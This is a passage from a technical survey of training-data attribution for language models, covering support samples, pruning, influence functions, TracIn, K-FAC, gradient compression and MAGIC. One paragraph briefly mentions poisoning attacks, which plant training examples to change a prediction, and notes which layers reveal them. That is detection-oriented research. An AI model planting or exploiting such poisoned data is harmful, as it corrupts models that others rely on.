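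Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to low scorers mattering more for the hidden states than for the output vectors. The output vectors are sums in which low scorers have little weight, so they can be fitted well on a sample rich in high scorers. Training the whole model on such a sample produces worse hidden states because it contains too few low scorers. They attribute the poor result of using support samples alone to overfitting. The new output vectors fit the retained examples slightly better, reducing the number of support samples among them from 1.29 million to 1.18 million, but turn many omitted examples into support samples.

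Their table also shows that the test loss rises and falls with the number of support samples in the full set, and they found the same in further tests. Adding text from WikiText-103, a larger collection with 117 million examples, lowered both the test loss and the number of support samples. A stronger penalty on large weights did not help, and neither did dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the input vectors during training. We should expect the two numbers to match closely when a support sample is defined as an example with a loss above 2.3.

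### A rival explanation for the reversal

Statisticians have long known that choosing data by how surprising the outcome is distorts the probabilities a model learns. *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) studies the two-outcome version of weighted sampling. The method keeps each example with a probability equal to the absolute value of its coefficient under a preliminary model. If that model is good, the outcomes that remain are close to fair coin tosses, whatever the original odds were, so Fithian and Hastie add the preliminary model's parameters back after fitting.

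*Local Uncertainty Sampling for Large-Scale Multi-Class Logistic Regression* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2016) shows that, with many possible outcomes, each outcome's share of the retained data is proportional to its true probability times its probability of being kept. Suppose three tokens can follow a context with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each example is kept with a probability of 1 minus that of its token. The tokens then make up 0.44, 0.39 and 0.17 of the retained data. A model trained on this sample without a correction assigns too low a probability to the most likely token.

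Keeping only support samples is far more drastic. If *all* follows a context 90 percent of the time, and the original model has learned this, the reduced set contains every other continuation of that context and never *all*. The new model learns that *all* does not occur there. The table fits this account well. After the whole model trained on support samples alone, 2.36 million of the 2.37 million examples were support samples, and the model almost never gave the true next token a probability above 0.1.

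Weighted sampling skews the proportions, and Li and colleagues describe no correction for this. Random removal leaves the proportions intact, so it could perform better than weighted sampling even if low-scoring examples had no special role in forming hidden states.

However, the skew should also hurt when only the output vectors are retrained, yet weighted sampling did better in that case. One possible reason is that the original model overfits, with a loss of 3.28 on its training data and 5.08 on test data. A sample with fewer memorized passages makes the output layer less confident, which may improve its predictions on new text. The advantage is only 0.05, although the methods ranked in the same order in a larger model.

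Another of Li and colleagues' results supports their explanation more than the table does. They compared the losses of two retrained models on the original 1.29 million support samples. The model trained only on those samples had a loss of 6.43. The model trained on a random sample had a loss of 6.17, even though its training data included only about 0.70 million of them. Li and colleagues treat the two losses as almost the same. But a skewed sample cannot easily explain why the first model did worse, because that model was tested on the same data it trained on. Low-scoring examples seem to have helped the other model predict the hard examples too. However, if Li and colleagues again picked the checkpoint with the lowest loss on ordinary validation text, they may have stopped the model trained on support samples before it had fitted its own data.

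A more direct test would be to freeze the hidden states of each retrained model, fit a new output layer to all 2.37 million examples, and compare the test losses. This would remove the skew from the output layer, so any remaining difference would come from the hidden states.

### Why dropping easy data often works elsewhere

The bad result for support samples alone seems surprising given research on data pruning, which tries to train on less data without losing performance. *Data Pruning* (2026) repeats that field's common advice to drop easy examples first when data are abundant. Paul and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10 and trained whole networks on the rest with no loss of accuracy.

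Part of the difference is that a picture normally has one right label, which stays the same when only the hard pictures are kept. Keeping only the surprising tokens, however, changes which tokens follow a given context in the training data. Even with pictures, accuracy dropped sharply when Paul and colleagues pruned very heavily, and they suspect that the hardest examples alone leave out whole kinds of images.

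The strongest theoretical case for hard examples also avoids the skew. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) analyzes a linear classifier with N input dimensions and P examples. When P is much larger than N, the best choice is to keep only the 2N hardest examples, and the error then shrinks in proportion to N/P instead of its square root. But "hard" here means close to an estimated class boundary, so an example's hardness depends on its input and not on its label. The analysis also assumes noise-free labels and fixed input features. When data are scarce, as WikiText-2 is for a network with about fifty parameters per example, the best choice is to keep the easier examples or all of them, depending on how accurate the estimated boundary is.

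*When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023) pruned language-model training data by whole sequences of 2,048 tokens. Models of 124 million parameters were trained from scratch on the web text sequences with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity under another model. Training on the middle half gave a perplexity about 1 percent better than training on the full dataset, and keeping the lowest-perplexity sequences was never the best choice. Each sequence contains both predictable tokens, such as commas, and surprising ones, such as unexpected verbs, so pruning whole sequences changes next-token probabilities much less than selecting individual tokens does. A model may therefore be able to do without easy sequences even if it needs easy tokens.

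### Reading predictions from the middle layers

Li and colleagues found more low scorers in higher layers, which they take as further evidence that low scorers help form the hidden states. They trained a new output layer on each layer's hidden states and counted the low scorers. The count stayed fairly low through the early layers, jumped between the fifth and sixth, and kept growing toward the top. Punctuation made up much of the increase at the sixth layer.

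The conclusion doesn't follow. An example counts as low-scoring at a given layer if its true next token gets a probability above 0.1 from that layer's hidden state. A rising count of these examples means that deeper layers allow better predictions, which would be true no matter which examples had shaped those layers.

The same pattern appears in larger models. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) decoded the intermediate layers of four models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B. When Llama 3 8B's final choice was a determiner such as *the*, that word first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, compared with about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to how common a token is and how much context is needed to predict it. They measured what a trained model computes at each layer, but not which training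 data shaped those computations.

An example shapes the lower layers through its gradient, which reaches them through the final hidden state. There, the gradient is a sum of output vectors weighted by the example's coefficients. When the coefficients are close to zero, almost no gradient reaches the lower layers. An example that scores low at the end of training must therefore have had most of its effect on the hidden states earlier, before the model learned to predict it.

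This may also reconcile Li and colleagues with Paul and colleagues, who argue that high-scoring examples drive feature learning. In Paul and colleagues' image networks, the similarities between examples' gradients changed faster among high-scoring images throughout training. But Paul and colleagues computed their scores within the first epochs, while Li and colleagues used the finished model. An example that a model learns early could therefore score high by one measure and low by the other.

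## Can an example's importance be predicted before training?

Li and colleagues argue that being a support sample is an "intrinsic" property of an example for a given dataset and model configuration. Their main evidence is a classifier that uses features of an untrained language model to separate support samples from other examples with about 80 percent accuracy. Much of that accuracy may come from knowing the next token.

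### The classifier experiment

The idea came from the retraining experiments. Li and colleagues compared a model trained only on the original support samples with one trained on a random sample, and found little difference in how well the two did on the support samples. They took this as a sign that low scorers do little to help a model learn the hard examples. But the original model, trained on everything, had a loss of 5.30 on the support samples, compared with 6.43 for the model trained on them alone. Adding the 1.08 million low scorers therefore roughly tripled the typical probability of the correct token. Li and colleagues set this comparison aside because the training sets differ in size, but the extra data are all low scorers, so the comparison is directly relevant to whether low scorers help.

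Their second argument is that a classifier can predict which examples will be support samples. They tested this as follows:

1. They trained the language model on WikiText-2 and used the final checkpoint to label all 2.37 million examples as support samples or not.
2. They went back to an earlier checkpoint, such as the untrained model with its random starting parameters, and computed features of each example.
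3. They trained a linear classifier or a small neural network to predict the labels from the features, with 1.90 million examples for training, 0.24 million for validation and 0.24 million for testing.

The features were either hidden states or the gradient of the true next token's probability with respect to the model's parameters. The full gradient has over 100 million entries, so it was compressed to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between vectors.

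| Features | Numbers per example | Depend on the true next token? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess "support sample") | 0 | No | 54% |
| Final hidden state | 768 | No | about 65% |
| Hidden states of all layers | 9,984 | No | 66% |
| Gradient, untrained model | 4,096 | Yes | about 80% |
| Gradient, trained model | 4,096 | Yes | 85% |

Although the features are available before training, the labels come from a fully trained model. The method therefore can't select data for a first training run on a new corpus unless a classifier fitted to another corpus also works on the new one.

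Li and colleagues treat 85 percent accuracy as an upper limit and infer that the boundary between support samples and other examples is unclear. However, the trained model's probability for the true next token determines the label, so a classifier given that probability could be right every time. The 15 percent error more likely arises because the projection loses information or because the classifier is too weak to use what remains.

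### The gradient contains the next token

A model computes its hidden states from the context alone, so a classifier that sees only hidden states has to guess whether the next token will be hard to predict without knowing what it is. The gradient does depend on that token. By the same calculus as in the representer theorem, the part of the gradient that belongs to the output vector of a token v is

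gradient of p(y | x) with respect to θ_v = p(y | x) × c_v × h

where y is the true next token, c_v is the example's coefficient for v, and h is the final hidden state. An untrained model gives every token a probability of about 1/50,257. The coefficient is therefore almost 1 for the true next token and about −0.00002 for any other, and nearly all of the output-layer gradient lies in the 768 entries for the true next token. The gradient that reaches the lower layers also identifies the token. It starts out proportional to the difference between the true token's output vector and the average output vector. Before training, this difference is random, but it is the same every time the token occurs.

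With 1.90 million labels, a classifier could learn how often each token is a support sample. Even rough estimates would work well for some tokens, since most verbs are support samples and most punctuation marks are not.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, provide figures for estimating how well simple counts could predict loss. They trained five 124-million-parameter models with the GPT-2 architecture on web text, then measured the loss on a million tokens of unseen text. The logarithm of a token's frequency explained 27 percent of the variance in final loss. Adding the token's probability given the previous four tokens, counted from the corpus, and a few minor features raised this to 61 percent. If losses followed a bell curve and the threshold split the examples in half, these predictors would classify about 67 and 79 percent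 of examples correctly. This is only a rough estimate, because the corpus is different and real losses do not follow a bell curve. But it suggests that word counts, without a neural network, might classify close to 80 percent of examples correctly.

The obvious baseline is a table that records whether most of each token's labeled examples are support samples and predicts that majority label every time the token appears. Li and colleagues do not report this baseline or one based on frequency. Another useful test would measure accuracy among examples with the same next token, such as *and*, where neither identity nor frequency can help. If the gradient classifier still did well there, it would be using information about individual contexts. If it did no better than the table, its success would mean that some words are harder to predict than others, which is true but much less surprising.

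### Difficulty scores from image classification

Researchers had already studied how early the important examples can be identified in image classification. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted forgetting events, in which a network misclassifies a picture it had classified correctly the last time it saw it. On CIFAR-10, 31 percent of the pictures were "unforgettable" in all five training runs, meaning that the network learned them and never got them wrong again. Removing the 30 percent of pictures with the fewest forgetting events left test accuracy about the same. Ranking the pictures by forgetting events gave reasonably good agreement with the final ranking only after about 25 of the 200 epochs (passes through the training data), and the ranking took 75 epochs to become very stable.

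Paul and colleagues wanted a score that works earlier, so they proposed EL2N, the average length of an example's error vector. For a language model, EL2N would summarize an example's coefficients for the whole vocabulary in one number. If the true token has probability p, the length lies between 1 − p, when the remaining probability is spread thinly, and 1.41 × (1 − p), when it all falls on one wrong token. In a single run, a support sample therefore has a length of at least 0.9, and any example with a length above 1.27 is a support sample.

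EL2N is a substitute for GraNd, the average length of an example's gradient over all parameters, that takes less computation. Paul and colleagues proved that when an example is left out of one training step, the change in how fast the loss falls on any other example is at most a constant times the length of the omitted example's gradient. An example with a short gradient therefore has little effect at that step, though one with a long gradient may also have little effect because gradients can cancel. The error vector is a good substitute for the gradient when the gradients of the logits are roughly perpendicular and similar in length.

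Paul and colleagues dropped half of CIFAR-10 using scores from only the first few epochs of training, averaged over ten runs. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, they could drop a quarter of the images with little or no loss of accuracy. Scores from a single network worked less well.

The original paper also reported that GraNd scores worked when computed before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, could not reproduce this and traced it to a software bug. The library loaded the latest checkpoint when the step was set to 0, so scores meant to come from untrained networks came from trained ones. With the correct checkpoint, pruning by these scores did no better than random pruning, and Paul and colleagues withdrew the result.

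Kirsch also explains why scores from untrained models are uninformative. In a linear softmax classifier, the gradient's length is the length of the error vector times the length of the input vector. Before training, the error vector has about the same length for every example, so the score mainly measures the length of the input vector. On CIFAR-10, the two were strongly correlated.

The length of the output-layer gradient is even less useful in an untrained GPT-2, because it barely differs between examples. The error vectors all have a length of almost exactly 1, and a normalization step gives the final hidden states nearly equal lengths. The classifier of Li and colleagues must therefore rely on the gradient's direction and on labels from the finished model. Its success does not support the withdrawn claim that an untrained network's own scores identify important examples.

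### Is difficulty a property of the data?

Toneva and colleagues also used the word "intrinsic". They found a correlation of 0.89 between the forgetting counts of different training runs, and concluded that the counts reflect properties of the data rather than quirks of training. Paul and colleagues made a similar claim for EL2N because they could use one network's scores to prune data for another with a different architecture.

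One of Toneva and colleagues' own experiments weakens this conclusion. They took MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way. The share of unforgettable pictures fell from 92 to 75 percent. The scrambling is reversible, so it destroys no information, but convolutional networks look for patterns among neighboring pixels. A network that treats all pixels alike should find both versions equally hard, so the added difficulty depends on the kind of network.

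Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, tested this more directly by comparing many difficulty scores on CIFAR-10. A single underlying dimension accounted for about 85 percent of the variation among the scores, so different scores mostly measure the same thing. Individual rankings were much less reliable. The researchers averaged scores over five runs and split the pictures into an easy half and a hard half. When they repeated this with five new runs, 5 to 20 percent of the pictures moved to the other half. Difficulty also depended on the architecture. For most scores, the difficulty of eight well-chosen pictures was enough to tell two types of network apart perfectly. Kwok and colleagues conclude that nobody can define an example's difficulty independently of the other training data, the model and the training algorithm. Gintare Karolina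 Dziugaite co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced EL2N.

Scores may be more repeatable for language models. Across the five models of Chang and colleagues, which differed in their starting parameters and the order of the data, the final losses on individual tokens had a correlation of 0.98. This supports the claim by Li and colleagues only for a fixed dataset and model configuration. If the corpus mentioned *Burnetts* as often as *Plunketts*, its *etts* might no longer be a support sample, although the example itself would be the same. The property depends on the rest of the corpus, so "intrinsic" is a misleading word for it.

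### Rankings that change during training

A score that is repeatable at the end of training can still be a poor guide at the start. In *Sample-Adaptive Zeroth-Order Post-Training*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied methods that fine-tune a language model without computing gradients, by nudging the parameters in random directions and comparing the losses. To find out which examples should get more computation, they separately calculated the exact length of each example's gradient at several checkpoints of RoBERTa-large, a model with about 350 million parameters. The rank correlation between the lengths at the start of fine-tuning and those at update 20,000 was 0.52 for film reviews but only 0.12 for sorting questions by type.

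The scores of individual reviews changed during training, even though their words and labels stayed the same. On a scale where the average example scores 1, a review with the phrase "over-dramatic at times" fell from 3.1 to 0.2 as the model learned to classify it correctly. Another review, which contained both "amateurish" and "a minor treat", rose from 0.8 to 10.9 as the model went from classifying it correctly to misclassifying it. Because of such changes, choosing examples throughout training in proportion to their initial gradient lengths gave noisier updates, relative to the best possible choice, than adjusting the proportions along the way.

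This is evidence against treating an early score as permanent, but it does not refute Li and colleagues. Their classifier predicts an example's final status, which could be predictable even if the ranking changes a lot during training. Wan and colleagues also measured gradient lengths over all parameters, and they started from a pretrained model about to learn a narrow task from 512 examples per class. Training on next-token prediction from scratch could behave differently.

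Rankings also change during pretraining. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, tracked a 70-million-parameter model's losses on metaphorical words. The rank correlation between loss and word rarity peaked at 0.95 after 128 training steps, when ranking these words by loss was almost the same as ranking them by rarity, and then settled near 0.6.

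## How are scores estimated when every layer counts?

Output-layer scores leave out an example's effect on the hidden states. An estimate that includes this effect has to account for how the example changes the parameters of the lower layers.

### What the output layer misses

Four years after proposing output-layer contributions, Chih-Kuan Yeh argued against relying on them for text. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) attributes their unreliability to a "cancellation effect". Examples change the last layer's weights in opposite directions, so many get large scores even though the weights change little overall.

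The effect was easy to see in the bias parameters (constants added to a layer's outputs) of a small network that sorted news articles by topic. Excluding its word embeddings, the network had 102 biases and 21,120 weights. Summed over training, the gradients for the biases were slightly larger than those for the weights, but the biases moved only about a sixth as far as the weights.

Yeh and colleagues then scored examples with one layer at a time. For each query, they removed the top proponents, retrained the network, and measured its output for the correct class. That output fell by an average of 0.077 when the scores came from the first layer, 0.065 with all layers, and 0.016 with the last layer. This is good evidence against using the last layer alone. All the layers together did nearly as well as the first, so the evidence for using the first layer alone is weak.

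A language model's first layer holds the word embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens. The gradient for a word's embedding is zero unless the text contains that word, so comparing two texts' embedding gradients involves only the words they share. Unlike a keyword search, this comparison also depends on context, because each gradient passes through all the higher layers. The gradients for *not* had a similarity of 0.34 between *I do not like him* and *I do not like to read*, but −0.05 when the other sentence used *not only*.

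The gap between layers was wider in BERT, an older language model that Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned to classify news articles. Removing the top proponents lowered the output by 0.166 with embedding scores, 0.021 with last-layer gradients and 0.016 with the last-layer contributions from Yeh's earlier paper. The drop was 0.090 with a score that matched keywords and used the model only for its prediction errors.

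All these models were classifiers, and Yeh and colleagues warn that their finding about the last layer may not hold for models that generate text. A four-topic classifier has only four output vectors, and every example changes all of them. In a model that generates text, an example mostly changes the output vectors of the true next token and a few likely alternatives, so the changes may cancel out less.

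Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute this explanation. They added noise to standard language-understanding datasets, fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters, and used the scores to choose 30 percent of the examples for removal. Attention layers in the middle of the network gave the best scores, and cancellation in a layer did not reliably predict how useful it was. Ranking the examples within each layer and combining the ranks often worked better than averaging the raw scores, because averaging lets layers with large gradients dominate. But Vitel and Chhabra were looking for examples that harm a model in general, whereas Yeh and colleagues were explaining single predictions, so the best layer could well differ.

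Poisoning attacks, in which someone plants training examples to change a particular prediction, are a simpler reason not to rely on any single layer. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that some attacks are easy to see in the last layer and others are visible only in the first, even with the same dataset and architecture.

### Deriving the influence function

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from one trained model. It uses the gradient g_i of the loss on training example i, the gradient g_q of the loss on the query, and the curvature matrix H of the training objective. In principle, all three cover every parameter in the network.

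1. Add a small extra weight ε to example i in the objective. The best parameters now depend on ε.
2. At the best parameters, the gradient of the new objective is zero. It consists of the old objective's gradient plus ε g_i.
3. As ε grows from zero, the parameters move at some rate r. The old gradient then changes at the rate H r, and the extra term adds g_i. The total must stay at zero, so H r + g_i = 0, which gives r = −H⁻¹ g_i.
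4. Each of the N examples has a weight of 1/N in the average, so removing one means setting ε to −1/N. The parameters shift by about (1/N) H⁻¹ g_i.
5. The query's loss changes by the dot product of its own gradient with that shift:

estimated leave-one-out effect = (1/N) g_q · H⁻¹ g_i

Replacing g_q with the gradient of the logit explains a logit instead of a loss. Hammoudeh and Lowd credit step 3 to Cook and Weisberg's 1982 work on regression. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to the loss on a query.

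The inverse curvature accounts for the other training examples. When curvature is high in some direction, the training loss rises quickly as the parameters move that way, so removing one example moves them only a little. Removing the same example can move them much further in a direction where curvature is low.

The derivation assumes that the objective has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, but neither is true of a deep network. The objective's curvature is zero or negative in some directions, which leaves H without a usable inverse, so researchers add a small constant to its diagonal, a step called damping. They often have to choose the constant without any true effects to check it against. The formula also describes a small adjustment to a finished model, whereas retraining starts again from random parameters. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe an argument by Bae and colleagues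 that influence functions instead approximate the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions near their current values.

The other obstacle is the size of H. For the 117-million-parameter model of Li and colleagues, it would have about 14 quadrillion entries. Koh and Liang use a procedure that multiplies H by a vector without forming H, and repeat it until they have an approximation of H⁻¹ g_q. Taking the dot product of this approximation with each training gradient then gives all the scores. This saves memory but is still slow, because the whole calculation starts over for every query. Hammoudeh and Lowd mention several hours for a single query.

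### The output-layer score as a special case

The contribution from the representer theorem is an influence function with most of its parts removed. If only the output vectors can change and the output to explain is the logit of a token v, the gradient of this logit with respect to θ_v is the query's final hidden state h, and its gradient with respect to every other output vector is zero. The gradient of example i's loss with respect to θ_v is −c_i h_i.

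The curvature has one part from the penalty on large parameters and another from the losses. The penalty's part is 2λ on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, so if it is the only part we keep, multiplying by H⁻¹ just means dividing by 2λ. The estimated change in the logit when example i is absent is then

(1/N) × h · (−c_i h_i) / (2λ) = −c_i (h_i · h) / (2Nλ)

This is the negative of the example's contribution, so subtracting a contribution is the same as using an influence function that ignores how the errors on the remaining examples change once the output vectors move.

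In the four-example calculation, using the full curvature of the output layer brings the estimates closer to the results of retraining. The model gave A a probability of 0.6 in the context (1, 0). Retraining without the example whose next token was B raises that probability to 0.741, while subtraction gives an estimate of 0.835 and the full curvature gives 0.711. For either of the A examples, retraining gives 0.500, subtraction 0.400 and the full curvature 0.519.

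The remaining error is partly because H still includes the removed example. Leaving that example out of H gives 0.735 for the B example. This correction is large with four training examples but negligible with millions.

### Comparing gradients directly

The way to include more layers that takes the least computation is to drop the curvature and use the dot product g_q · g_i. This requires one gradient per training example (g_i) and one per query (g_q). *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a software library for attribution, uses a shortcut that avoids building most of these gradients.

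The shortcut relies on the structure of a layer that multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights. At one token position, the gradient for that matrix is determined by two much shorter lists, the layer's input a and the gradient e at the layer's output. The dot product of two such gradients is the product of two ordinary dot products:

similarity in one layer = (a_i · a_q) × (e_i · e_q)

At the output layer, a is the final hidden state and e is the example's list of coefficients with the signs reversed. The similarity of the hidden states is the same as in the contribution, but a comparison of the two predictions' errors across the whole vocabulary replaces the single coefficient.

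A longer text has a pair of lists at every position, so the calculation must compare every position in one text with every position in the other. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, storing the lists takes less space than storing the full gradient if the text has fewer than 614 tokens. Liu and colleagues estimate how many operations each option needs for each layer and choose the one that needs fewer. Both options give the same scores.

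Without the curvature, the scores don't down-weight the gradient directions that most training examples share. Examples with large gradients also dominate the scores, just as badly predicted examples dominate the output-layer contributions.

### Adding up the steps of training

Gradients from the finished model miss most of the effect of examples that the model learned early. TracIn avoids this by asking a different question. Instead of imagining a training set without the example, it splits up the drop in the query's loss that occurred during the actual training run. If each step used one example, the drop at that step would belong to that example. Real steps use batches, so TracIn estimates each member's share:

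TracIn score = sum over the steps that used example i of (learning rate / batch size) × g_i · g_q

Both gradients are computed with the parameters at that step. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that two identical examples can get scores that differ by orders of magnitude because they appeared in different batches at different times. The practical version saves a limited number of checkpoints and compares the query with every training example at each one, so identical examples get equal scores. The method's original experiments on finding mislabeled examples used every thirtieth checkpoint.

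TracIn needs no curvature calculations and works on models that haven't finished training. It can also show when during training an example mattered. However, its formula assumes plain gradient descent. Language models usually train with Adam or AdamW, which rescale each parameter's gradient and carry over part of the previous updates. The formula also treats each step's effect as permanent, although later steps may undo it.

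*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) derives nearly the same formula from game theory. An example's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it to the training set, taken over every possible order of adding the examples. Computing this exactly for a dataset of N examples can take 2^N trainings, so the paper computes Shapley values within each training step's batch and adds them up over the steps. If a step's effect on the query's loss is the sum of the examples' separate effects, the order makes no difference, and each example's value for that step equals its TracIn term.

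A more accurate version adds a curvature term, which splits credit between similar examples in a batch. Suppose a step with one example would lower the query's loss by 0.375, and a step with two copies of it would lower the loss by 0.5. Each copy gets a score of 0.25, the average of the 0.375 it contributes if added first and the 0.125 it contributes if added second. Removing one of the two copies would raise the loss by only 0.125. The scores are computed during training, so a developer has to choose the queries beforehand.

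### Approximating the curvature layer by layer

K-FAC is a way to keep the curvature at an affordable size. James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced it in 2015 for training networks, and researchers later adopted it for influence functions. It ignores interactions between layers, then simplifies the curvature within each layer:

1. Run training text through the finished model. For each layer, average the products of every pair of input entries, which gives a matrix A. Do the same with the gradients at the layer's output, which gives a matrix G.
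2. Treat the layer's curvature as the Kronecker product of A and G, a large matrix made by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other.
3. Invert A and G separately, with damping, and multiply the query's gradient by both inverses.
4. Take the dot product of the result with each training gradient.

For the layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have 5.6 trillion entries, while A and G together have 10 million. Step 2 is accurate only if the inputs and the output gradients vary independently, a convenient assumption that need not hold for language models. EK-FAC relaxes this assumption by keeping the main directions of A and G but measuring the curvature along each combination of them directly, which adds one number per weight.

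Ten million entries are still over four times the number of weights in that layer. For this reason, *Bergson*, another attribution library (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), spreads the matrices over several processors. On a machine with eight A100 processors, it could handle models of up to 14 billion parameters with EK-FAC and up to 72 billion with plain gradient dot products.

The output layer is the worst case, because with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens its G would have 2.5 billion entries. Liu and colleagues include only the attention and feed-forward layers in their speed tests, leaving out the output layer and the word embeddings. A score advertised as using the whole network may therefore omit the parameters that an output-layer score describes. The score still depends on the output layer indirectly, because the gradients for all earlier layers are backpropagated through it.

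### Compressing the gradients

When there are many queries, storing all the training gradients once and reusing them would be convenient. For Li and colleagues' model and corpus, the gradients would take about 550 terabytes at two bytes per number. Random projection, which they used for their classifier, replaces each gradient with a shorter list of random combinations of its entries.

*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) introduced LoGra, which makes influence functions practical for models with billions of parameters. Liu and colleagues describe the method as shrinking a layer's input and its output gradient separately before combining them. If each is shrunk to 64 numbers, the gradient of the 768-by-3,072 layer has 4,096 numbers instead of 2.4 million, and the full gradient never has to be computed. The curvature matrices shrink in the same way.

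TrackStar, from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), builds a searchable index:

1. Compute a gradient for every training passage, rescale it with Adam's running averages, compress it and store it.
2. Make one pass over the data to estimate the curvature from the compressed gradients.
3. For each query, compress its gradient in the same way, correct both sides for the curvature, rescale them to length 1, and compare the query with every stored passage.

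The computation required grows in proportion to the size of the model and of the dataset. The largest model in the TrackStar paper had 8 billion parameters and trained on 365 million passages, or 160 billion tokens. TrackStar can score every passage, whereas earlier methods often scored only a few candidates picked by keyword search and so could not find influential passages with different wording.

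Compressing gradients adds noise, which matters most when the corpus is large. If a projection reduces each gradient to 4,096 numbers, the error in the cosine between two gradients is typically about 0.016. Among 2.37 million unrelated examples, the largest errors would reach about 0.08, so some of these examples would outrank ones with a weak but real connection to the query.

Random projection also works poorly with Adam. Adam rescales each parameter differently, so the rescaling has to happen before the projection mixes the parameters together. Liu and colleagues instead keep a random selection of the gradient's entries unchanged, which lets them apply Adam's rule exactly to each one, using the running averages from the training step that used the example.

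### Long gradients and short texts

Rescaling gradients to length 1 prevents a few passages from ranking high for every query. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a related method, RelatIF, which divides a training example's influence score by the length of the parameter shift the example causes. An example then ranks high if it affects the query a lot relative to how much it changes the model overall.

When gradients are summed over tokens, longer passages tend to have larger gradients. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* reports this difference between ordinary web passages and single-sentence facts. Without rescaling, a long passage can score well simply because of its length.

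With rescaling, very short texts have the advantage instead. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens, whose gradients all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and one of them matches the query's gradient exactly. The whole passage's gradient has length 10, so its cosine with the query is 0.1. A text containing only the matching token would have a cosine of 1, although the two texts affect the query equally. A stray heading or caption fragment could therefore outrank an informative paragraph. Scoring pieces of equal length avoids this problem, and Quirke et al. and Liu et al. both do so in their timing tests.

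### Differentiating through the training run

Training is a long calculation, so in principle one can differentiate the final result with respect to the weight of each example, just as ordinary training differentiates the loss with respect to each parameter. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, do this exactly. For plain gradient descent, with the losses in each batch added together, the method works as follows:

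1. Fix the starting parameters and the order of the data. Train the model and save its state at some of the steps.
2. Compute the gradient of the query's loss at the final parameters, and call it q.
3. Go back one step by reloading or recomputing the parameters from before it. For every example in that step's batch, add the learning rate times q · g_i to the example's score.
4. Replace q with q − (learning rate × H q), where H is the curvature of the batch's loss at that step.
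5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the start of training.

TracIn uses the query's gradient from when the model trained on the example. MAGIC starts with the query's gradient at the end of training and carries it back through every step after the example, so it accounts for how those steps strengthened or undid the example's effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd discuss HyDRA, an older method with the same aim. The full version of HyDRA was about 1,000 times slower than a simplified one that sets the curvature in step 4 to zero.

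Fixing the randomness changes what the scores mean. Most attribution methods estimate how a newly trained model would turn out on average, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom ask how this particular model would have turned out with different data. That question has an exact answer because it excludes the variation between runs that makes ordinary leave-one-out effects hard to measure. Averaging the scores over several starting points would recover the average effect that most methods estimate.

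The method also requires smooth training, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the effect. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training recipes are not smooth in this sense, but that small modifications can often fix them. Without smoothness, even an exact derivative may not predict the effect of removing a whole example.

Going backward through training takes either a lot of disk space or a lot of repeated computation. The original algorithm saves a number of states that grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps, but it recomputes many steps several times. Quirke and colleagues offer a version that recomputes less but saves about as many states as the square root of the number of steps, or around 100 states for 10,000 steps. For a 7-billion-parameter model, each state takes 84 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, including Adam's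 two running averages.

SOURCE is a compromise between MAGIC and an ordinary influence function. It divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each segment, so it needs only a handful of checkpoints.

### Training on the query instead

The formula g_q · H⁻¹ g_i gives the same number when the query and the training example swap places. Instead of asking how a training example affects the query, one can therefore train briefly on the query and see which training examples the model now predicts differently. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, do this in both directions:

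1. Starting from the finished model, take ten small steps that lower the loss on a generated text. Separately, take ten steps that raise it. Both use a rough curvature estimate, with one number per parameter, to limit damage to everything else the model has learned.
2. Compute the loss on every training text under both new models.
3. Score each training text by the absolute difference between its two losses.

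No step requires a training example's gradient once the curvature estimate exists. The price is two passes over the training data for every query.

To test whether using both directions helps, Berdoz and colleagues took one training step on the three highest-scoring texts and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. It changed by 101 percent with both directions, 83 percent with only the steps that raised the loss, and 23 percent with only those that lowered it. They suggest the two directions capture complementary signals. Some gain is also expected mathematically, because errors proportional to the square of the step size are the same in both directions and cancel when one loss is subtracted from the other.

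Taking the absolute value is harder to justify when the goal is explanation, because a training text that supports the generated sentence can get the same score as one that opposes it. Keeping the sign would take no extra computation.

### Scores for single tokens

Most of these methods score passages, but some can work with single tokens. RapidIn, a retrieval system from 2024, stores compressed training gradients and uses them to find training texts that influenced individual tokens of a model's answer.

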